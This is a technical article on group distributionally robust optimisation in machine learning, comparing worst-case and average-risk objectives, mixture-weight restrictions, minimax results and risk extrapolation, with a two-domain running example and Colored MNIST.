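# Group distributionally robust optimisation in domain generalisation: worst-case risk, mixture objectives and harder domains

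## Domains, risks and the objectives being compared

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains one predictive model on data from several sources, aiming to make its error on the worst source as low as possible. Standard training instead minimises the average error over the pooled data. The two methods give different models when no single model is best on every source, and the choice between them matters when nobody knows in advance which source, or mixture of sources, the model will be used on.

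Models are often used in domains that were not in their training data. A laboratory trains a tumour detector on tissue images from a few hospitals, and other hospitals then adopt it. Ecologists train an animal recogniser on one set of automatic cameras and install it on new ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten datasets that includes both cases. On its hospital data, a standard model was 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on images from a hospital outside the training set. The two figures come from different test images, so some of the gap may be due to harder images at the new hospital.

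### Domains, groups and risks

A domain, or environment, e is a source of data with its own joint probability distribution P_e over inputs X and outcomes Y. Examples include subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025, *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*). The training data are assumed to come from m domains. Covariate shift occurs when two domains differ only in their inputs, as when one hospital's scanner produces darker images than another's. Domains may also differ in how the outcome depends on the input, which is called concept shift.

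A predictor f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad that prediction is once the outcome is known. The risk of f on domain e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where E_e denotes the average over data drawn from P_e. In practice nobody observes this quantity. With n_e examples from the domain, one computes the average loss on those examples, the empirical risk, and hopes that it is close. The formulas in this section use the true risks, which keeps the choice of objective apart from the problem of having too little data.

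A group is a labelled subset of the training data, and the worst case is taken over all the groups. The groups are often the domains themselves, but they can be finer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds image dataset by pasting bird photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and most birds appear on the matching background. Crossing label with background gives four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and a model that has learned to rely on the background will misclassify these images. The training data include group labels, but the model does not receive them at test time.

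Choosing the groups amounts to making an assumption about how the data will change. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, suggest grouping by class, by sub-category within a class, or by the time and place of collection, because data gathered in the same circumstances will probably rise or fall in frequency together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a group that is too coarse can hide failures within it, while one that is too small gives a noisy estimate of its risk.

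### Average risk and worst-case risk

A mixture is the distribution produced by picking a group at random, with probability λ_e for group e, and then drawing an example from that group. Because risk is an expectation, the risk of a fixed predictor f on a mixture is the weighted average of its group risks, Σ_e λ_e R_e(f).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, minimises the average loss over the pooled training set. With n examples in all, this amounts to

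minimise over f: Σ_e (n_e / n) R_e(f)

apart from sampling error. ERM is therefore training for one particular mixture, and the weights of that mixture are an accident of how much data each source supplied. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, asked why anyone should want that mixture as the target. Their setting was federated learning, in which many phones or other devices jointly train a central model while their data stay where they are. Whether a phone takes part can depend on whether it is charging or connected to the internet, neither of which has much to do with who will use the finished model. They imagine a large pool of expensive phones, 70% of whose users are technical people, and a small pool of other phones with 5% technical users. A model trained on the pooled data would mostly fit the owners of expensive phones, even if the wider public it is meant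 for looks like the small pool.

A similar problem arises in medicine. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), the groups are patients with different combinations of medical tests, and the training proportions reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination. These proportions shift as clinical practice changes.

Group DRO removes the dependence on n_e / n. Its objective is

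minimise over f: max_e R_e(f)

so that the only risk that counts for a given predictor is its largest one. This is also the predictor's risk under the worst possible mixture of the groups, which is why the same objective goes by the name of risk interpolation. Freni and colleagues call it maximum risk minimisation.

The longer name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a wider family of methods that minimise the worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. That set could be every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, with no groups, but for classification this achieves very little. Hu and colleagues studied an adversary that raises the error rate by reweighting individual examples, up to a limit. Every misclassified example has the same loss, so the adversary does best by shifting as much weight as the limit allows onto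 the mistakes, and the resulting error depends only on how many mistakes there were originally. Ranking classifiers by adversarial error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error (until the adversarial error reaches 100%), and the robust method selects the classifier that suits the training distribution. Hu and colleagues' remedy was to let the adversary change only the proportions of whole groups, which is a much smaller freedom and one that someone who knows the application can reason about.

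### A running example with two domains

The smallest case that separates the two objectives has two domains and no inputs. In domain A the outcome is always 0. In domain B the outcome has mean 1 and variance d. The predictor is a single number t, the same for both domains, and the loss is the squared difference between t and the outcome. The risks are

R_A(t) = t² and R_B(t) = (t − 1)² + d.

Suppose for now that d = 0, so the outcome in B is always 1, and that 90% of the training data come from A. ERM minimises 0.9t² + 0.1(t − 1)², and setting the derivative to zero gives t = 0.1. The worst-case objective minimises the larger of t² and (t − 1)². As t goes from 0 to 1, the first rises and the second falls, so the minimum is where they cross, at t = 0.5.

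| Objective | t | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk if 90% of test data are from A | Average risk if 90% are from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Which predictor is better depends on the test data. If they resemble the training data, ERM has a much lower average risk, 0.09 against 0.25 for the worst-case predictor. ERM stays ahead as long as B supplies less than 30% of the test data. Above that share the worst-case predictor has the lower risk, so it protects against a large shift towards B.

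Hu and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real data. On a letter-recognition task, with the classes as groups, standard training had an ordinary error rate of 14.3%, which rose to 36.6% under the worst change in class proportions they allowed. Their group-level method had an ordinary error rate of 19.3% and a worst-case rate of 22.5%.

In the running example, the ERM answer equals B's share of the training data, so collecting more data from B raises it. Weighting the two domains equally gives t = 0.5, which is also the answer that minimises worst-case risk. Such balancing is common in practice, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes it as a simple and effective baseline. Equal weighting matches the worst-case answer here because A and B are symmetric, and the two answers differ once d is positive.

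Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help ERM either, because ERM gives t = 0.1 even with unlimited data. Mohri and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. In their example, two clients contribute equal amounts of data, all with the same input. One client's label is always 1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled fit assigns probability 1/4 to label 0, and its worst cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label) is log(4/√3), about 0.84. Assigning probability 1/2 instead lowers the worst loss to log 2, about 0.69. The client with random labels alone determines this answer, a complication the running example avoids for now by setting d = 0.

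The conflict between A and B also depends on the predictor being a single number. If the input revealed the domain, a flexible enough model could predict 0 in A and 1 in B, achieving zero risk in every domain and minimising both objectives. Large neural networks often come close to zero risk on their training data.

### Changed proportions and unseen domains

Researchers use group DRO on two problems that are easy to confuse. Koh and colleagues distinguish them by writing the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains from one long list, with different weights.

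In subpopulation shift, every test domain already appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. The usual goal is a low error on the worst domain. One example is a classifier of toxic online comments, where the domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention. The standard model was right on 92.2% of comments overall but on 56.0% in its worst group. Because average accuracy doesn't show this gap, researchers studying subpopulation shift report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

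In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, stress that the learner has no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled. With unlabelled test data, the problem would be domain adaptation, which is easier. The learner must therefore assume something about what stays the same between the training domains and the new one. The usual measure of success also differs, as Koh and colleagues describe the typical goal as a low average error on the test distribution.

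Group DRO addresses the first problem directly, since its objective is the quantity one wants to minimise. On unseen domains it may or may not help. Suppose the running example also has a domain C, absent from training, where the outcome is always 2. The worst-case predictor has risk 2.25 there and ERM has 3.61. If the outcome in C is always −1 instead, the worst-case predictor again has risk 2.25, but ERM has only 1.21. One cannot tell from the data in A and B which C to expect. Koh and colleagues ran group DRO on their unseen-domain datasets for completeness, but noted that its developers designed it for subpopulation shift.

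Some applications combine the two problems. In a satellite-image task from the same benchmark, the test images come from later years than any training image and cover the same regions of the world in different proportions. A domain with only a handful of training examples also doesn't fit clearly into either category.

Researchers also disagree about whether the worst case is the right thing to minimise when the test domain is new. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe the standard formulation as a game in which the learner commits to a predictor and an adversary then picks the test domain from an allowed set. They object that real test domains are seldom chosen by an adversary, so the formulation is often more cautious than it needs to be, though they accept it where safety is critical.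 The method in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) instead aims for low average risk over new environments. This seems a reasonable goal for someone who will deploy a model at a hundred hospitals and cares about the total number of errors, though it is less reasonable for the patients of the one hospital where the model fails.

### Origins

Preparing for the least favourable case is an old idea in statistics, for which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, cite Abraham Wald's decision theory of 1945. To find one linear regression that would work across all the regimes in a large dataset, they proposed maximising the variance explained in the worst group, a slightly different quantity from raw risk. They illustrated the method by forecasting the euro–dollar exchange rate a minute ahead. A pooled regression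 fitted the early part of the training period well and then deteriorated, while theirs, fitted to three consecutive blocks of the same data, performed more evenly and held up on later data. Hu and colleagues applied the group-level worst case to classifiers, with a limit on how far the proportions could move. Mohri and colleagues came to worst-case mixtures through federated learning, and also saw them as a notion of fairness between clients. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large neural networks, allowing any mixture of the groups, and supplied a training algorithm that scales to such networks. Krueger and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "risk interpolation" in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* to contrast it with their own proposal, which lets some of the weights go negative and so reaches beyond the mixtures.

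Learning theorists study much the same problem under the name multi-distribution learning, and *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) discusses both agnostic federated learning and group DRO under that heading. Applications have since spread well beyond image classification. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists language modelling under a changing mix of topics, choosing data proportions for pre-training, aligning models with the preferences of different groups of people, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

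## Worst-case risk and its relation to mixtures

A short argument shows why minimising the worst-case risk over m groups also minimises the worst-case risk over all mixtures of them. It is harder to say whether ordinary training on some fixed mixture would produce the same predictor. If there is always such a mixture, group DRO is only a way of choosing data proportions, and anyone who already knew the right proportions could use ordinary training instead.

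### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Fix a predictor f and take any non-negative weights λ_e that sum to one. No group has a risk above the largest one, so

Σ_e λ_e R_e(f) ≤ Σ_e λ_e · max_e R_e(f) = max_e R_e(f).

Placing all the weight on the worst group turns the inequality into an equality. The largest risk over mixtures therefore equals the largest risk over single groups, so minimising one over f also minimises the other. Sagawa and colleagues reach the same result from linear programming. The risk on a mixture is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights. Each corner puts all the weight on one group. With three groups, for example, the set is a triangle with one corner for each group.

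In the running example, let w be the share of the mixture that comes from B. The ERM predictor's risk on the mixture is 0.01 + 0.80w, which is highest at w = 1. The worst-case predictor's risk is 0.25 for every w.

The argument applies only when the performance measure is an average over examples. Expected loss and error rate are such averages, but the area under the ROC curve, a common measure in medicine, is calculated from pairs of examples, one positive and one negative. A mixture includes pairs from different groups, so a classifier can score worse on the mixture than on any group alone.

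The predictor must also stay fixed while the weights vary. If the learner can refit for each mixture, the best t for a mixture with share w of B is t = w, with average risk (1 − w)w² + w(1 − w)² = w(1 − w). This risk is zero at w = 0 and w = 1 and largest at w = 1/2, so an even blend is the hardest mixture to fit, even though for any fixed predictor no mixture is worse than the worst pure domain.

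### Limiting how far the weights can move

The full worst case includes test data drawn entirely from one group. Someone who knows this will not happen can restrict the group weights, and two simple restrictions connect the worst case with an average.

The first is a floor: every weight must be at least c, where c lies between 0 and 1/m. Give each group its minimum c. That uses up mc of the total weight, and the remaining 1 − mc can go anywhere, so the worst choice is to put all of it on the worst group. The largest risk under the floor is therefore

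(1 − mc) · max_e R_e(f) + c · Σ_e R_e(f),

a formula that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also gives. At c = 0 it is the group DRO objective. At c = 1/m the first term vanishes and the plain average over groups remains. With four groups and a floor of 0.1, the objective is 60% worst case and 40% plain average. (Floors below zero allow negative weights and give risk extrapolation.)

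If every group has the same floor, raising it moves the weights towards equality. To reach ERM instead, one can set each floor in proportion to the group's share p_e of the training data, so that λ_e ≥ c·p_e with c now between 0 and 1. The objective is then (1 − c) times the largest risk plus c times the ERM risk.

The second restriction caps the weight q_g on each group g at p_g/α, with α between 0 and 1. No group's share can then grow by more than a factor of 1/α, so at α = 0.5 a group's share can at most double. To build the worst permitted mixture for a given predictor, we raise the weight of the highest-risk group to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the weights sum to one. The resulting risk is the group-level conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average loss over the worst α share of cases. At α = 1 every cap binds and the objective is the ERM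 risk. When α is no larger than the smallest p_g, any group can take all the weight, so the objective is again that of group DRO.

In the running example, B supplies 10% of the training data, so α = 0.5 caps its weight at 0.2. When t is below 0.5, B has the higher risk, and the worst mixture gives it the full 0.2. The objective is then 0.8t² + 0.2(1 − t)², which is minimised at t = 0.2. More generally, if B's weight is capped at u, the solution is t = u for u up to 0.5. For larger u it stays at t = 0.5, because A has the higher risk beyond that point.

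| Restriction on the weights | Range of B's weight | t | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shares only (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Cap, α = 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Floor at 80% of training shares | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Cap, α = 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Floor of 0.3 on each domain | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None (group DRO) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

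The cap helps only if it is roughly right. If B rises to 20% of the test data, the capped predictor has an average risk of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for ERM and 0.25 for the full worst-case predictor. If B rises to 50%, the capped predictor's average risk is 0.34, while the full worst-case predictor's is still 0.25.

A partial restriction may also leave the solution unchanged. With floors proportional to the training shares, t stays at 0.5 until c exceeds 5/9, so the ERM risk can make up more than half of the objective without changing the solution.

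Sagawa and colleagues write the capped problem in a second form, which replaces the weights with a single threshold β:

minimise over f and β: β + (1/α) Σ_g p_g · max(0, R_g(f) − β).

Only groups whose risk exceeds the threshold contribute to the sum. At t = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the best threshold is A's risk, 0.04, and the expression equals 0.04 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.16. The average under the capped weights is also 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

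Caps can also apply to individual examples, which helps when group labels are unavailable. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes an objective that gives each of n training examples a weight of at most 1/(αn). The worst case is then the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. This is an upper bound on the training loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, because spreading the weight evenly over such a group respects the cap. The bound can be loose when α is small. The smallest group in Waterbirds is about 1.2% of the training images, so covering it means minimising the average loss of the worst 1.2% of all images, many of which may be hard or mislabelled images from other groups. In the paper's experiments, this objective gave clearly lower worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, which trains a first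 model and then upweights the examples that model got wrong.

Another way to move from the average to the worst case is to keep the weights fixed and raise the risks to a power. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, study least-squares regression with the objective (1/m) Σ_g R_g^(p/2). At p = 2 this is the average risk over groups, and as p grows the largest risk increasingly dominates. They show that p need not be very large, because at p = log₂ m (about 10 for 1,000 groups) the p-norm of the groups' root-mean-square errors is at most twice the largest of them. In the running example, with the training shares as weights, this objective gives t = 0.1 at p = 2, about 0.32 at p = 4 and about 0.44 at p = 10. Every group still affects the objective at any finite p, whereas the group DRO objective depends only on the groups with the largest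 risk.

### When a fixed mixture gives the same predictor

In the running example, training on a mixture with share w of B gives t = w, so every predictor in the table is also the ERM solution for the mixture with share t of B.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and θ* minimises the worst-case risk, then the uncertainty set contains a distribution Q* such that θ* also minimises the ordinary risk on Q*. A convex loss never curves downwards as a function of the model's parameters, so it has no separate valleys. Linear regression with squared error and logistic regression both have convex losses. The result, their Proposition 1, assumes that the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters θ for every example, and that the parameter set and the uncertainty set are convex, closed and bounded. Mixture sets with floors or caps also meet the conditions on the uncertainty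 set.

The proof treats the problem as a game. A learner picks θ, an adversary picks a distribution Q, and the learner pays the expected loss h(θ, Q). In group DRO the learner moves first and the adversary responds. Suppose the adversary had to move first. It would pick the Q for which the learner's best reply is most costly, and it could not gain from the change of order, since moving second is never a disadvantage. In general, then,

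max over Q of min over θ of h(θ, Q) ≤ min over θ of max over Q of h(θ, Q).

Because h is convex in θ and linear in Q, the two sides are equal by a standard minimax theorem. Both optima exist, since the sets are closed and bounded and h is continuous. Let θ* and Q* be the optimal choices of the learner and the adversary when each moves first. Since the two values are equal, (θ*, Q*) is a saddle point, meaning that Q* is a worst distribution for θ* and θ* is a best reply to Q*. We need the second property for the proposition.

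In the running example, the risk is the same whether the adversary or the learner moves first. If the adversary chooses w first, the learner's best reply is t = w, which gives a risk of w(1 − w). This is largest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If the learner moves first, it chooses t = 0.5, and the worst-case risk is again 0.25. The weights that reproduce group DRO are therefore those of the mixture that is hardest to fit.

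The saddle point also limits which groups can have weight. Since Q* is a worst mixture for θ*, it can include only groups whose risk equals the maximum. Any group with lower risk under the final predictor has weight zero, so its data have no influence at the solution. The weights can be very uneven, as in the two-client example from Mohri and colleagues, where the client with random labels has all the weight.

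Proposition 1 guarantees that θ* minimises the risk on Q*, but there may be other minimisers, so training on Q* may not return θ*. If the running example used absolute error instead of squared error, the risks for t between 0 and 1 would be t in A and 1 − t in B. Group DRO would again give t = 0.5, and the matching mixture would again weight A and B equally. On that mixture, every t between 0 and 1 has the same average risk, 0.5, so ordinary training might return t = 0, which has risk 1 in B. This cannot happen with squared error, because each mixture has a unique minimiser.

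Without convexity, the proposition fails. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a dataset of two equally likely points and a model with one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, whereas the minimiser of the weighted loss has a worst-case loss of 1.0 for any weights on the two points.

Minimising a weighted average of losses can miss the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose one model has losses 0 and 1 on the two points, another has 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. The worst-case objective selects the compromise. A weighted average never does, because the compromise always averages 0.6, while the specialist that does well on the more heavily weighted point averages 0.5 or less. If the compromise had a loss of 0.4 on each point, equal weights would select it. Weighting therefore misses compromises whose loss is higher than the average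 of the specialists' losses. If the user can tolerate randomness, choosing between the two specialists by a coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, which is lower than the compromise's 0.6.

### Stationary points and minimisers

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to them. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows the weaker result that, under certain conditions, a minimiser of the worst-case risk is a first-order stationary point of some weighted sum of the domain risks, with non-negative weights. The slope of the weighted sum is zero in every direction at such a point, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

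To derive the weights, one introduces an extra variable L and rewrites the problem as

minimise L over θ and L, subject to R_e(θ) ≤ L for every e.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, attach a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0 to each constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero makes the multipliers sum to one, so they are mixture weights. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives Σ_e λ_e ∇R_e(θ) = 0, where ∇R_e is the gradient of domain e's risk. The conditions also make λ_e zero for any domain whose risk is below L.

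Arjovsky introduces the proposition by saying that robust learning is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the training errors. This is correct for convex risks, except when several points tie for the minimum of the weighted average. In general, the claim is stronger than the proposition, because a point where the weighted average has zero slope need not minimise it.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, remove one of the technical conditions, and their proof makes it clearer why the weights exist. Suppose θ* is a local minimum of the worst-case risk. If no weighted average of the group risks' gradients at θ* is zero, then there is a direction that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with every gradient. A small step in the opposite direction lowers every group's risk, including the largest, which contradicts θ* being a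 local minimum. Some weighted average of the gradients must therefore be zero, and its weights define the mixture.

In the running example, the gradients are 2t in A and 2(t − 1) in B. Their weighted average is 2(t − w), which is zero exactly when w = t. This gives the implied weight on B without solving any training problem. At t = 1.5 the gradients are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so no mixture can cancel them, and reducing t lowers the risk in both domains.

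The condition therefore rules out only predictors that one could improve for every group at once. To show how little that may mean for ordinary training, Słowik and Bottou give an example with two costs that depend on one parameter w (here a model parameter, not a share of B):

C₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw² and C₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²,

where ε is a small positive number. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. The larger of the two costs is smallest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. Their slopes there are equal and opposite, so w = 0 is a stationary point of the equal mixture, as the theorem requires. It is also a local maximum of that mixture. At w = 2, ignoring the small ε terms, the costs are about 1.00 and −0.76 and their average is about 0.12. Training on the mixture would therefore move away from the robust solution, sacrificing one group for a large gain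 on the other.

The problem arises because both group risks curve downwards at w = 0, so any mixture of them does too. If all the group risks curve upwards at the worst-case solution, that solution is a local minimum of the mixture. It may not be the global minimum, but gradient training that starts close enough will settle there. People train neural networks by following gradients from some starting point, so being a local minimum is arguably the more relevant standard for them. By that standard, the gap between group DRO and a fixed mixture is narrower than the counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues suggests.

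How often trained networks end up in downward-curving regions is an empirical question. Słowik and Bottou cite measurements showing that, along the paths training takes in large networks, the loss surface is nearly flat except in a few directions where it curves upwards. They infer that large networks often avoid the problem, but accept that a definite statement would need more evidence and a formal framework. Their caution seems right. In their earlier preprint, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they note that weak downward curvature is always present, even when training has stopped making progress. The measurements also concern ordinary training, which tends to leave strongly downward-curving regions anyway, so they provide little evidence about whether better worst-case solutions lie where training does not go.

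### Changing the objective or changing the data

These results bear on a dispute about biased models. Some researchers blame the training data and want to rebalance them, while others blame minimising an average. Słowik and Bottou argue that each side is partly right, and illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on a majority and a minority group that need different decision boundaries. Standard training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while group DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average weights the two groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, group DRO lowers the share of people classified correctly.

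Słowik and Bottou's theorem supports the data side to the extent that each group DRO problem has a mixture on which the robust solution is at least stationary. It does not yield a single unbiased dataset for every purpose, because the right mixture depends on the loss, the model, the choice of groups and how much error one will accept in each group. They express this last choice by subtracting a constant r_g from each group's risk before taking the maximum.

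With these constants, the converse also holds. If θ* is a local minimum of the risk on some mixture, and each r_g equals the risk of θ* on group g, then θ* is also a local minimum of the largest adjusted risk, max_g (R_g(θ) − r_g). Every adjusted risk is zero at θ*, so a nearby predictor with a lower maximum would have a lower risk than θ* in every group. It would then also have a lower risk on the mixture, which contradicts θ* being a local minimum there.

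In the running example, the ERM predictor t = 0.1 minimises the larger of t² − 0.01 and (1 − t)² − 0.81. Ordinary training thus behaves like a worst-case method in which a risk of 0.81 in B is just as acceptable as a risk of 0.01 in A. This does not help in choosing the constants, since they can only be read off after training. It does show that choosing data proportions involves a judgement about acceptable errors, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. Słowik and Bottou suggest that people may find it easier to argue about the constants than about mixture weights, because error levels, unlike mixture weights, have natural reference points.

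The theorem extends to infinitely many distributions, provided that they don't spread out without limit. Słowik and Bottou apply it to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to make a classifier get them wrong. Each way of altering the images produces a different distribution, and robust training minimises the worst risk over all of them. The theorem therefore implies that the robust classifier is a stationary point of ordinary training on some distribution of images. That distribution depends on which alterations count as invisible. A definition that is too narrow leaves the classifier open to attacks outside it, while one that is too broad includes changes that would also confuse a person. The difficulty then lies in specifying the allowed alterations, which corresponds to specifying the list of groups in group DRO.

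Neither approach can lower a group's risk below what the chosen model could reach if optimised for that group alone. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise first finding this lowest risk for each group. For a small group, this may mean adding data from other groups, with a weight tuned on held-out examples from the small group. If the lowest risk is unacceptable for some group, they see no point in using group DRO and recommend looking for the cause, such as poor data or an unsuitable model. They also advise deploying the finished system on a trial basis and inspecting its worst errors, which may reveal a group that nobody had listed.

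### What the worst-case objective adds

For convex problems, group DRO contributes by finding the weights. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on the robust solution, so computing them amounts to solving the group DRO problem in its dual form. Common substitutes, such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size, are guesses that may not be close to the right weights. Trial and error would need a separate training run for each combination of weights, which means 3,003 runs for six groups with weights in steps of 0.1. Group DRO algorithms instead adjust the weights during a single run.

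The counterexamples prove that, for non-convex problems, the objective can also favour solutions that no weighting would reach, but it is doubtful that anyone obtains such solutions in practice. The usual algorithms alternate between improving the model on the current mixture and shifting weight towards the groups with high risk. Słowik and Bottou show that a method of this kind fails to find a robust solution that is not a local minimum of the matching mixture, because the training step keeps moving away from it. They conclude that running such an algorithm is in practice equivalent to minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture. This seems a fair conclusion about the algorithms in common use, but it would not apply to a method that lowered the largest risk directly.

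## What a guarantee over mixtures says about the test domain

No mixture of the training groups can give a predictor a higher risk than its worst group does. If the test distribution is such a mixture, every predictor f, including one trained by ERM, therefore satisfies

R_test(f) ≤ max_e R_e(f).

This bound holds even when the mixture weights are unknown. But relying on it for the test domain requires confidence that such weights exist, and the training data cannot show this because they contain nothing from the test distribution.

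### Which domains are mixtures

In the running example with d = 0, the outcome is always 0 in A and always 1 in B. A new domain where the outcome is always 0.5 is not a mixture of A and B. The equal mixture has the same mean, but its outcome is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, never 0.5. Mixing changes how often each kind of example occurs but cannot create a new kind.

The bound happens to hold in this case because squared error is convex in the outcome, so for any outcome between 0 and 1 the error of t is at most the larger of t² and (1 − t)². It can fail once the prediction depends on an input. Suppose the input is always 0 in A, always 1 in B and always 0.5 in the new domain. A predictor with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 has zero risk in both training domains and therefore in every mixture, but the training risks don't constrain its value at 0.5. If f(0.5) = 3 and the outcome in the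 new domain is 0.5, the risk there is 6.25. Similarly, a model trained on daytime and night-time camera images may have low risk on every mixture of the two and high risk on images taken at dusk.

The mixture set is also small, because m groups give only m − 1 free weights, however many dimensions the data have. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that group DRO need not assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels. If that relation differs between two training domains, the mixture set includes both versions and the mixtures between them. But real domains can differ in many other ways. A new hospital has its own scanner, patients and staining procedure, and a weighted average of the training hospitals would reproduce them all only by chance. The paper compares this to drawing points from a circle, where each point lies outside the convex hull of the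 others unless it coincides with another.

### Colored MNIST

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues designed a dataset, Colored MNIST, on which the difference matters a great deal. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a predictor that classifies the shapes perfectly is still wrong 25% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green to match its label, with some mismatches, whose rate varies by domain.

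| Domain | Colour disagrees with label | Error when following colour | Error when following shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Training 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Test | 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

With the two training domains as groups, the worst-case error is 0.20 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so group DRO selects colour. Combining the two cues does not lower the error, because colour is more reliable in both domains and the combined classifier follows colour whenever they conflict. Every mixture of the training domains has a mismatch rate between 10% and 20%, so the guarantee of 0.20 holds for all of them. It does not apply to the test domain, where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

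Neural networks behave much as we would predict from the table. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Now let the groups be the four combinations of colour and label. Following colour gives an error of 0 in the two groups where colour and label match and 1 in the other two, so its worst-case error is 1. Following shape gives an error of 0.25 in every group, and no predictor can have a lower worst-case error. Among digits of either colour, only the shape separates the two labels, and the shape is wrong a quarter of the time, so the errors in that colour's two groups must average at least 0.25. Group DRO over these four groups therefore selects shape.

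The test domain is a mixture of these cells, with weight 0.45 on each mismatched cell and 0.05 on each matched one if the two labels are equally common. The guarantee of 0.25 holds there, and it would hold for any other mismatch rate. Only the list of groups has changed, not the model, the loss or the training images. However, the error on the training domains rises to 0.25, from 0.10 and 0.20.

Splitting groups never shrinks the mixture set, since every mixture of the old groups is also a mixture of the new ones. Splitting helps only if the groups are split by whatever changes at test time. If the digits had been split by stroke thickness, the classifier that uses colour would still have had the lowest worst-group risk. Each new group must also contain some training data, and the distribution of images within it must be the same in every domain. Colored MNIST ensures this by construction,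 but real data will satisfy it only roughly.

*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) reports an experiment of nearly the same design with chest X-rays. In its two training sets, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from the US National Institutes of Health and the rest from a hospital in Guangzhou. The test set reversed the proportions. Group DRO over the two training sets was 91.2% accurate in training and 53.0% in the test, about the same as ERM at 91.6% and 52.7%. Grouping by hospital and diagnosis might well have brought the test set inside the mixture set, if every combination appeared in training.

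### Extrapolating the risks

When nobody knows which attribute to group by, one can instead keep the original domains and enlarge the set of weights. Risk extrapolation (REx) lets weights go negative, down to some limit −k, while still requiring them to sum to one. The closed form from the previous section, with a floor of −k, becomes

max_e R_e(f) + mk · (max_e R_e(f) − average of the R_e(f)).

The objective is the worst-case risk plus a penalty for how far the worst risk exceeds the average. With two domains, the penalty is k times the difference between their risks.

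On Colored MNIST, the worst-case risk is 0.20 + 0.10k for following colour and 0.25 for following shape, so shape has the lower risk once k exceeds 0.5. Weights of −7 on the training domain with 10% mismatch and 8 on the one with 20% give a mismatch rate of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which reproduces the test distribution exactly. A learner with k = 7 would therefore have a valid guarantee for the test domain. A learner with k = 1 would also have chosen shape, without knowing how far the colours would shift.

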